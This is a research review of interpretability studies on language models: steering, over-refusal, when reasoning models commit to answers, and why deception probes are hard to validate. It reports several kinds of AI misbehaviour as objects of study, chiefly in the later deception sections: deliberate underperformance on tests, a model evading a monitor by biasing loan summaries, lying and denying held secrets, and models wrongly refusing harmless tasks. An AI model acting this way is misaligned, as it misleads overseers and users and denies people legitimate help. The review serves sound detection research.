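Only strong steering corrected more cases than it made wrong, and it still left 76% of the misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods don't reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct outputs.

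The weaker results may show even less than that. At strength 1, both the real and random directions corrected five to seven cases and spoiled five to seven. The researchers sampled the original replies at temperature 1 but generated the steered ones with greedy decoding, so some replies would probably have changed without any steering. Oddly, the autoencoder edits changed no classifications, even at double strength or with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits, but a technical fault could have had the same result.

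Strong steering outperformed the random direction, at least at strength 5, so the difference between caught and missed hazards has some influence on the reply. But this doesn't show that the model had recognised the hazards it missed. The steering direction had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases, so the model may have represented the missed hazards as less hazardous.

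### Harmless requests that the model refuses

The opposite error is refusing a harmless task, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied such refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by embedding ordinary, alarming and harmful text in five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis. They counted any refusal of a harmless task as an error, whatever the text contained. Some people would disagree when the text to translate asks how to make chlorine gas.

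At layer 12, the activations grouped clearly by task, and the wrongly refused requests lay among answered requests for the same task. The researchers measured the grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated groups. The score peaked at 0.45 for tasks but at only 0.17, in a later layer, for refused and answered requests within a task.

The overall distance between activations is a poor guide to the information they contain, so it doesn't show that the model classified these requests as harmless and refused them anyway. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Changing the task moves the first by 10, and whatever leads to refusal moves the second by 1. A refused translation request is then 1 away from accepted translation requests, but 10 away from refused sentiment requests. It lies among the accepted requests, even though the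 second number predicts refusal perfectly.

This could also explain an apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that the model's activations at the end of the prompt were close together for wrongly and correctly refused requests. Maskey and colleagues focused on the layer where the tasks differed most, and their five task templates made those differences large.

The erasure experiment suggests that the model partly treats these requests as harmful. Erasing the direction for correct refusals reduced those refusals from 65% to 20%, but it also reduced the mistaken ones from 55% to 25%. More than half of the mistaken refusals therefore seem to have depended on something that correct refusals also depend on. The rest may have other causes. A second method, which steered each task separately, eliminated the mistaken refusals and left correct refusals at 30%.

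Maskey and colleagues argue that mistaken refusals, unlike correct ones, have no single direction in common. In Llama, the best single direction accounted for 79.7% of the variation among the tasks' directions for correct refusals and 46.9% for mistaken ones. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B the differences were only 4 and 6 percentage points respectively, so the evidence for the claim comes mainly from Llama.

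### Whether the model "knew"

A probe trained on experts' labels may compute a judgement that the model never formed, much as a doctor may find a fracture in an X-ray that a colleague read as normal.

The inversion test does the most to rule this out, because it relies on the model's own answer. When the harm direction changes that answer from "No" to "Certainly", something in the later layers must be using the direction to answer a question about harm. But the test doesn't show that the model had judged a particular request harmful before answering it in an ordinary chat, because the question about harm may itself prompt the judgment.

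In the language study, the direction came only from high-resource languages, so labelled examples in the languages where refusal failed can't explain why it separates harmful from harmless requests there. The erasure results show that the models use the direction in high-resource languages. However, all the harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and all the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style that survive translation.

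Cao and colleagues also froze their probes, so the probes could not learn anything new from the further-trained models. Their results held for requests matched in length and for requests from new sources, though the probes were weaker on the new sources. But they claim only that the activations carry the information, not that the models use it.

Even when prompts are matched in wording, a probe's ability to detect harm doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide whether to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a harm probe on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that doesn't use attention, with harmful and harmless prompts matched in wording. A classifier given only surface features scored close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54, while the probe still separated the prompts. However, one of the places in the model where the probe detected harm did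 not control refusal.

The clinical study doesn't rule out that the judgement came from the probe rather than the model. Physicians provided the labels, the probe scored almost as well at the first layer as at the best one, and the steering experiments didn't test whether the model used the direction the probe found. The over-refusal study can't support the claim that the model knew a request was harmless, because its evidence is where the activations lie, not any judgement by the model.

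Models also carry information about harm before they learn to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that harm can be decoded from base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants. It also reports that the MLP layers push more strongly and specifically towards refusal after that training. Reblitz-Richardson also found that OLMo-3's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. It would therefore be strange to treat information about harm in a base model as evidence that the model knows it should refuse and chooses not to.

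The information is still relevant to later refusals. According to *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harm directions from late in a model's initial training can steer the finished assistant modestly, while directions from later training stages steer it much more effectively.

Even if the model did judge a request harmful, that judgement would not be a decision to refuse under the working definition, because it doesn't determine what the model does. In Cao and colleagues' most compliant model, the readings at the end of the request still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the model answered more than nine in ten of the harmful ones.

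To test whether a model had recognised the harm in a request it answered, researchers could append the question about harm to that request. Each activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the question can't change what the model computed while reading the request. If the model answers "Certainly", researchers could erase the harm direction from the request's tokens alone and ask again. A change to "No" would suggest that the answer relied on information the model already had when it complied. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have worked out the harm only when asked.

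## When an early leaning becomes a decision

A model that has recognised harm in a request may not decide whether to refuse until it has reasoned about the request. Probes can often predict the outcome earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues, for example, decoded tool calls before the first reasoning token. To tell whether such a reading reflects a decision or only a leaning, researchers need a method other than the probe for establishing when the model committed to an outcome.

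### Forcing an early answer

The usual method is to force an early answer. The model first reasons in full. The researcher then cuts the text after step k, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Repeating this for every k shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each step.

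Suppose a model takes four steps to answer a multiple-choice question and ends with B.

| Reasoning kept | None | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | A | B | B | B |

The forced answer first matches the final one before any reasoning. Someone who stopped looking there would conclude that the model had chosen B from the start. But after one step it would have answered A, so the second step still made a difference. If Aₖ is the forced answer after step k and n is the last step, commitment comes at

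k* = the smallest k for which Aₖ, Aₖ₊₁, …, Aₙ are all the same.

Here k* is 2. In such a short trace, that could be luck. If the forced answers were coin flips between A and B, the last three would match a quarter of the time.

The definition also describes only one run. If a researcher resamples steps 3 and 4 a hundred times and only 60 runs end in B, the model was merely leaning towards B after step 2, even though its answer never changed again in the original run.

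Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over four kinds of task, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Results differed greatly between tasks. The forced answer was the same at every step in 97.7% of runs when the model had to pick a tool from a fixed set, but in only 19.4% of runs on problems with numerical answers.

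On the numerical problems, the answer switched about seven times per run, often returning to its earlier value within three steps. Datta and colleagues therefore also computed a smoothed version, which counts a new answer only once it has held for several consecutive steps. This cut the average to 1.6 switches and raised the number of tokens after the last switch from 847 to 1,193. Smoothing is sensible for deciding when to stop generating text, but it can make the model seem to commit too early. It ignores a brief flip to A near the end, even though the model would have answered A had it stopped there.

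### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with a probe and a monitor that read only the text. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. The monitor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the answer the reasoning had reached so far or replied "N/A".

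Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, scored close to chance. The researchers suggest that the answer is readable only at certain tokens. They switched to an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the activation at each token so far and classifies the combined result.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. To measure this contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast was much weaker in that model.

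Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the first step onward.

The gap between probe and monitor shows that the text had not yet revealed an answer, but not that the activations held anything a good reader couldn't have guessed. The "N/A" option was meant to discourage the monitor from solving the question itself, but a strong model that did so would get most recall questions right, and so would predict most of DeepSeek-R1's answers without seeing its reasoning. A fairer test would use only questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, as Han and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The forced answers are better evidence,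 because they show that DeepSeek-R1 itself could already produce the answer.

Even on the recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and stayed there in only 215 of 522 traces (41%). Those traces contained fewer than half as many moments of backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration per step as the others (0.020 against 0.045), so such moments seem to accompany real uncertainty. It is unclear which comes first. On recall questions, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading in DeepSeek-R1 but to precede one in GPT-OSS, and the pattern changed with the size of the window examined.

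The probe can also save computation. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on recall questions and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.) However, accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers change, if newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. The savings are therefore a good reason to stop early but only indirect evidence that the model had committed to an answer.

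### A sudden jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, wanted to know how much each sentence of reasoning contributes to the answer. They studied three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded pᵢ, the probability the model gave to its most likely answer. The contribution of sentence i is

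Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

and the sentence with the largest Δ is the commitment boundary. If confidence runs 0.20, 0.25, 0.90, 0.92, the three sentences contribute 0.05, 0.65 and 0.02, and the boundary is the second.

Real traces often looked like this. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest contribution was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens in that model, depending on the task, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B, so up to 87% of the reasoning came after the boundary. Boppana and colleagues had found that question difficulty mattered most, but here the choice of model mattered more.

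The largest jump in confidence can differ from k*. A model's confidence could jump from 0.2 to 0.8 on a wrong answer and the model could later move to the right one at 0.9, in which case the boundary would mark where the wrong answer appeared. This seems to have been rare, since almost all the confident forced answers after the boundary matched the final one.

Scalena and colleagues also tested both sides of the boundary by corrupting gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. They shifted some of the numbers by up to 5, then forced the model to answer.

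| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. The researchers left the earlier part intact when they corrupted the later part, but when they corrupted the earlier part they removed everything after it, so the model had no further reasoning in which to detect the errors. Changing half the numbers in the later part still changed 28% of answers. The later reasoning rarely altered the answer in the original runs, but different later reasoning could have. Cox and colleagues found the same when they inserted misleading reasoning after a nearly perfect early probe reading.

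The share could also be quite different from 87% on an ordinary mix of questions, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filtering makes the result more interesting here, since the model didn't have these answers from the start. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the phrase used to force an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning.

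The probes predicted whether the model currently had no answer, a confident answer it would later drop, or its final answer, rather than which answer it would give. This is closer to commitment, because a model can be as confident in an answer it later drops as in its final one. The probe for gpt-oss-20b was trained on one set of mathematics problems. On new traces from that set, it fired within two sentences of the commitment boundary in 92% of cases and too early in 6%. On other tasks, it fired too early in 3% to 20% of traces. In each of these early cases, someone relying on the probe would have reported a commitment that the model had not yet made by this measure.

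### How often reasoning changes a refusal

For refusals, the evidence for early commitment comes mainly from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, whose probes predicted refusal from the first reasoning token in four open models. The researchers also compared each model with its reasoning turned on and off, sampling 32 replies per prompt in each mode. The majority response, refusal or compliance, was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both, so no model improved on both.

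A majority verdict can hide a large change, since a prompt that went from 32 refusals to 17 would count as unchanged. The researchers therefore also looked inside the reasoning. They cut it at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, sampled eight final replies from each cut and measured how much the replies disagreed. If a fraction q of them refuse, the disagreement is

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each reply were a fair coin flip, the average would be 0.875. The actual averages were below 0.2 even after only 20% of the reasoning. For scale, one dissenting reply in eight gives 0.44, so an average of 0.2 could mean that nearly half the cuts had one dissenter and the rest had none.

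Low disagreement shows that the text up to the cut largely determines what the model would output next, but it doesn't quite show that more reasoning wouldn't change the verdict. If the replies directly follow the cut, as the description suggests, all eight could refuse after 20% of the reasoning and all eight could comply after 60%, and disagreement would be zero both times.

A sentence-level test deals with this better. Three language models marked each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and the researchers looked for switches from one side to the other. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch. For each switch, they sampled 100 replies from just before it and 100 from just after. The refusal rate didn't change significantly across 71% to 92% of the switches. About three quarters of them came when at least 95% of the replies already agreed,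 so most of the apparent deliberation happened after the outcome was nearly settled. When a switch did have an effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text suggested, so the reasoning sometimes does decide the outcome.

### Predictable without a decision

A waiter may be able to predict a regular customer's order before she has chosen anything. Similarly, a request for bomb-making instructions makes a refusal predictable, whether the model decides to refuse immediately or only after 500 tokens of reasoning. An early probe reading could therefore reflect how clear-cut the request is rather than a decision the model has already made. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* acknowledges that some of its prompts may be this clear-cut.

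Clear-cut requests can raise the AUROC a long way. Suppose that a share t of requests are complete toss-ups at the time of the reading, and that the rest divide evenly between certain refusals and certain compliance. A predictor that recognises the clear cases and gives every toss-up the same middling score will rank a refused request above an answered one every time, unless both are toss-ups. Such pairs make up t² of the total, and the predictor gets half of them right, so

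AUROC = 1 − t²/2.

If 40% of requests were toss-ups, with nothing yet settled (t = 0.4), the probe could still have an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 for refusal would fit a toss-up share between about a third and a little over half. The low disagreement among replies suggests that the real share was smaller, at least once the models had written a fifth of their reasoning.

To test this account, researchers can train a classifier on the whole request and check whether the probe predicts better than it does among requests of the same kind. They also need a case where the model decides early, to check that the probe would detect an early decision. *Why2Speak* includes both. In its task, an assistant follows a group conversation and must either speak or stay silent. One version of Qwen3-8B reasoned before choosing, and another had extra training to choose immediately. The table gives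 the AUROC for predicting the model's own choice.

| Source of the prediction | Reasons first | Chooses immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | 0.631 | 0.621 |
| Activation before any reasoning | 0.664 | 0.997 |
| Activation 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 | – |
| Activation at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 | – |

For the model that reasoned, the probe did hardly better than predictions from the words of the conversation until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning. But a probe could tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, with 51% accuracy before the reasoning and 34% at the end, compared with 29% for shuffled labels. So the model's activations seem to have represented the kind of situation well before the model decided what to do.

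These results are good evidence against an early decision, but they don't exclude one. Both high probe scores come from just before a model writes its choice, which one model does immediately and the other does at the end of its reasoning. The scores may therefore partly reflect the upcoming word, which a rival-target test could check, and the comparison doesn't show that the probe would detect a decision made several hundred tokens before the model states it. Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes missed answers that an attention probe and forced answers could recover, and the probes in *Why2Speak* also read one token at a time. The sample was also small, at 196 cases. In complete conversations, as opposed to short reconstructed ones, the early activations predicted the choice somewhat better than the text did.

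When the same model was forced to answer after only the first half of its reasoning, 27.7% of its choices changed and about 72% matched the final choice. About 60% still matched when neutral filler of the same length replaced all the reasoning (40.3% changed). The first half of the reasoning therefore accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the agreement, so the 72% match alone doesn't show that the model had settled those choices by the halfway point.

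The filler result also shows a general weakness of forced answers. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B almost always chose to speak, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short pushes it back towards that default. The interruption may therefore be why an early answer differs from the final one, and a match may only mean that the default happens to be the same as the answer the model reaches by reasoning. Studies that use forced answers to find when a model commits to a choice need a filler control.

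### Early answers that don't last

A model may be able to give the right answer before it reasons, then lose that ability partway through. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes this on addition problems in versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table covers 100 problems with two or four digits and two versions of the model, each continuing from its own reasoning.

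| Reasoning before the answer | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% correct | 98% correct |
| First two thirds | 19% | 17% |
| All | 89% | 95% |

In nearly every run, the model gave the correct answer before the first word, but two thirds of the way through it usually gave a different one. The first correct answer is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has committed to it. The author warns against concluding that the model had lost the information needed for the full answer. When a run is cut off in the middle of a calculation, the most recent number is a partial result, and the model may report that number even though the information is still in its activations.

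Another result is harder to attribute to the interruption. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but the fine-tuned version had written complete reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. When given that reasoning, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the fully trained version gave it on seven. Since both versions could answer correctly at the start but usually answered wrongly after the faulty reasoning, the early state was at most a leaning.

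The study also applied a definition close to k*, under which a model has committed once its forced answer is correct at that point and every later one. Halfway through the reasoning on four- and six-digit problems, 0% to 18.8% of runs met this definition, depending on which version wrote the reasoning and which continued it. By the end, 40.0% to 84.4% did. These figures understate how often the models had committed to an answer, because they exclude runs that settled on a wrong one.

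Some apparent early decisions may be early beliefs that later decisions depend on. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) separated the two by having a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that followed a fixed rule. In each round, the model could cooperate or defect. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked what kind of opponent the model faced and what the model would do.

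In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's belief about the opponent wavered until about the 34th sentence, where the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated regardless of the model's own moves. Within about five more sentences, the model had moved firmly towards defecting. Over 250 games, the belief typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when the opponent copied the model's previous move. The choice of action typically settled only at 98%. A probe that read the belief at the halfway point might predict the action quite well, but the model would not yet have committed to that action.

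The model also sometimes moved from a right answer to a wrong one. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with the model wrong about who it was playing, it had given the right answer at some earlier point. But the model was forced to answer after every sentence, and there were only a handful of possible opponents, so a model that kept changing its answer would probably name the right one at some point by chance.

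## Whether a deception probe can be checked against real deception

A deception probe is harder to check than a refusal probe, because a refusal is visible in the model's reply and deception may not be. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a parcel has left the warehouse when it hasn't, the reply is false, but the assistant may have misread the order. It deceived the customer only if it believed the parcel was still there and intended to make the customer think otherwise. Whoever labels the example has to infer both the belief and the intention.

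Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't tell how well a deception detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Chughtai had worked with Goldowsky-Dill on the best-known deception probes.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues borrow a scheme for classifying deception from research on animals. Passive deception is outside the deceiver's control, as when a stick insect's shape fools predators. Conditioned deception responds to the surroundings but needs no plan, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of what the act will make someone believe. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically and would play differently against an opponent who could see the cards.

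Deception probes are mainly meant to detect tactical deception, such as a model underperforming on a test because it expects a low score to get it deployed. But many of the available examples may be only conditioned responses. One group of researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice, which the model could do without representing anything about what Alice will believe.

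Researchers need to vary the circumstances to find out which kind they have. Suppose a dog has learned to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

With language models, it can be harder to tell whether deception has occurred. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and a second copy used the summaries to make the loan decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a reflex rather than a plan to fool the monitor, but say that only further experiments could settle the question. Until then, nobody could tell whether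 a low reading from a deception probe on this model was wrong.

### Playing a part or believing the prompt

Most models are reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In one from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, a secret service agent must tell the President whether security has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before assuring him that all was secure. The reply counts as dishonest under MASK's rules because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini may have been writing a liar's dialogue as a novelist would, without trying to fool the reader.

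When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the suspicion of a test. A model could also identify as a test the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, in which it plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate backstory.

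A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. In one case study, Smith and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell Gemini that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini then said it was Qwen. Without that prompt it says it is Gemini, so a researcher who compared the two answers would label the Qwen answer a lie, even if Gemini believed it.

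The researchers tried to end the roleplay by writing "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After MASK scenarios, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. After the Qwen prompt, it did so only when given convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. To test whether Gemini was only following its system prompt, they changed the wording to "Pretend you are Qwen", and the request to stop then worked. They conclude that the original prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its answer an honest mistake.

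The control isn't decisive. "You are Qwen" doesn't describe a pretence that a user could call off, so a model that follows instructions might ignore the request to stop. A model keeping up a lie would also stick to its story. Smith and colleagues make the general point that questioning a model is usually a good way to learn what it believes, but not when the model may be sustaining a lie.

Animals are easier to interpret than language models because we know roughly what animals want. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it believes there is food there. We are much less sure what, if anything, a language model wants, and in a chat its only actions are more statements.

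### What the workarounds offer

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent is the one other researchers have since developed furthest. It spares them from labeling the model's intent, but they still need to label its beliefs.

Researchers can also label deception using the model's chain of thought. The label is clear when the model writes that it means to mislead someone, but deception that the model doesn't mention gets labelled honest. Every positive example contains words about deceiving, so a probe could learn to detect those words instead of the deception itself.

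Researchers can also train a model to hold a secret and deny it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically.

The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own and kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One model secretly assumes the user is a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The translation is good evidence that the model holds this belief, because it shows the belief affecting more than what the model says about the user's gender.

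Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary instructed lies but only 0.52 on the new models, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a misplaced threshold caused part of the drop in accuracy. The probe also did poorly when the researchers only instructed the original models to keep the secret about gender, so the extra training can't be the whole explanation.

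A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues recognise that researchers can't prove a model is lying without some way to detect the lie, so their tests can include only lies that some method can already detect.

They also found a discrepancy in the threshold code released with the original probes. Correcting it cut the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 7% of alarms would be real, compared with the 9% calculated earlier for a probe that catches 95%.

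Naturally occurring cases give better evidence of what a model believes when they involve agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, as when it deletes a file and then denies it. But these cases also have more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues expect many of them to be conditioned responses. For example, a model might learn to sound convincing only because an automatic grader rewarded it. Detecting such behaviour would still be useful.

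The remaining option is to train probes on simple cases and hope that they also detect tactical deception. Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can check whether this works without the missing examples of tactical deception, though they don't claim that it will fail.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception separated deceptive from honest replies in these scenarios with an AUROC of 0.918, and a probe trained on the scenarios scored 0.999 on instructed deception. These results are encouraging, but another language model scripted the scenarios, so Llama may have been role-playing.

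### Scores on other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors that work on one kind of lie also work on others. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

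*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of the settings. In the "convincing game", a model claims the opposite of its established self-description. In "harm-pressure choice", it picks a different answer than it does in neutral conditions. In "harm-pressure knowledge report", it denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose.

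Some of these labels are also questionable. On an early version of harm-pressure choice, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A deceptive model would be unlikely to reveal this to the user. The benchmark now uses less heavy-handed prompts.

Probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. One such probe, at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on the denials of knowledge, meaning it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

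They also trained probes on one set of lies at a time. The AUROC averaged 0.983 on the set used for training and 0.732 on the others, and it was below 0.5 in 6 of 30 pairings.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialised probes do better than a general one. For each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, they wrote a pair of honest and dishonest instructions and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B. The table compares the general probe's AUROC with the best specialised probe's on five of their ten test sets, all of which come from earlier work.

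| Test set | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates how well the specialised probes perform, because the researchers picked the best one for each test set after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance using separate examples, the average was only 0.721. Luck doesn't fully explain which probes did best, though, since the best probe on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance.

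A language model trained as a lie detector also does worse on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Transfer was best between similar settings. For example, training on one kind of lie in which a model denied having an ability helped detect a model that played chess badly on purpose.

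### What the failures point to

A probe could fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents that kind differently, or because the probe's training examples let it learn something other than deception, such as the presence of an instruction to lie.

The standard training method makes the second possibility hard to exclude. Each factual statement appears twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. Researchers cut off the end of the statement so that the probe can't classify it by whether it is true. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The paired examples differ only in the prompt, so the result would be much the same whether the probes detected an intent to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues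 conclude, or the instruction itself.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers inserted replies that stated no answer, so the replies didn't differ in whether the model was lying. Probes still separated the activations by the instruction the model had received.

Some deception probes seem to detect disobedience. When Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about known software faults, Natarajan and colleagues' general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The truthful answer went against the role, which called for protecting the company. This could also explain the score of 0.374 on known facts. If the prompts push the model to lie, a probe that detects disobedience will score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

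von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience by asking, for example, for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. They ran similar tests for how likely the reply was and for what a fictional character believed. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that went against instructions, passed all three. That is good evidence that better training data can fix some of the failures.

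*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also attributes poor generalization to the probe's reliance on the wrong parts of the activations, rather than to missing information. Its baseline probe, trained on role-play, scored 0.706 on an insider-trading test and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. The researchers split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they varied most. New probes trained on the test tasks using only those components reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the information needed for those tasks was present.

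Keeping only 14 or 15 components and refitting the probe on role-play alone raised the scores by 0.22 and 0.23. This doesn't prove there is a common signal, because the components were chosen using labelled examples from the test tasks. Among 100 components, some will separate two unrelated tasks in the same direction by chance, and this search would find them. A fairer version used a language model to pick components by reading role-play examples. It raised the score to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, so the evidence for a common signal is much stronger for insider trading.

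Training a probe on many kinds of lie at once often helps it detect them, but that doesn't prove that the lies share an internal state. Suppose the activation h₁ is 1 in lies told under pressure, h₂ is 1 in flattering lies, and both are 0 otherwise. A probe trained only on lies told under pressure reads h₁, so it scores 0.5 on flattering lies, which is no better than chance. A probe trained on both kinds can read h₁ + h₂ and detect every lie, even though the two kinds share no internal state.

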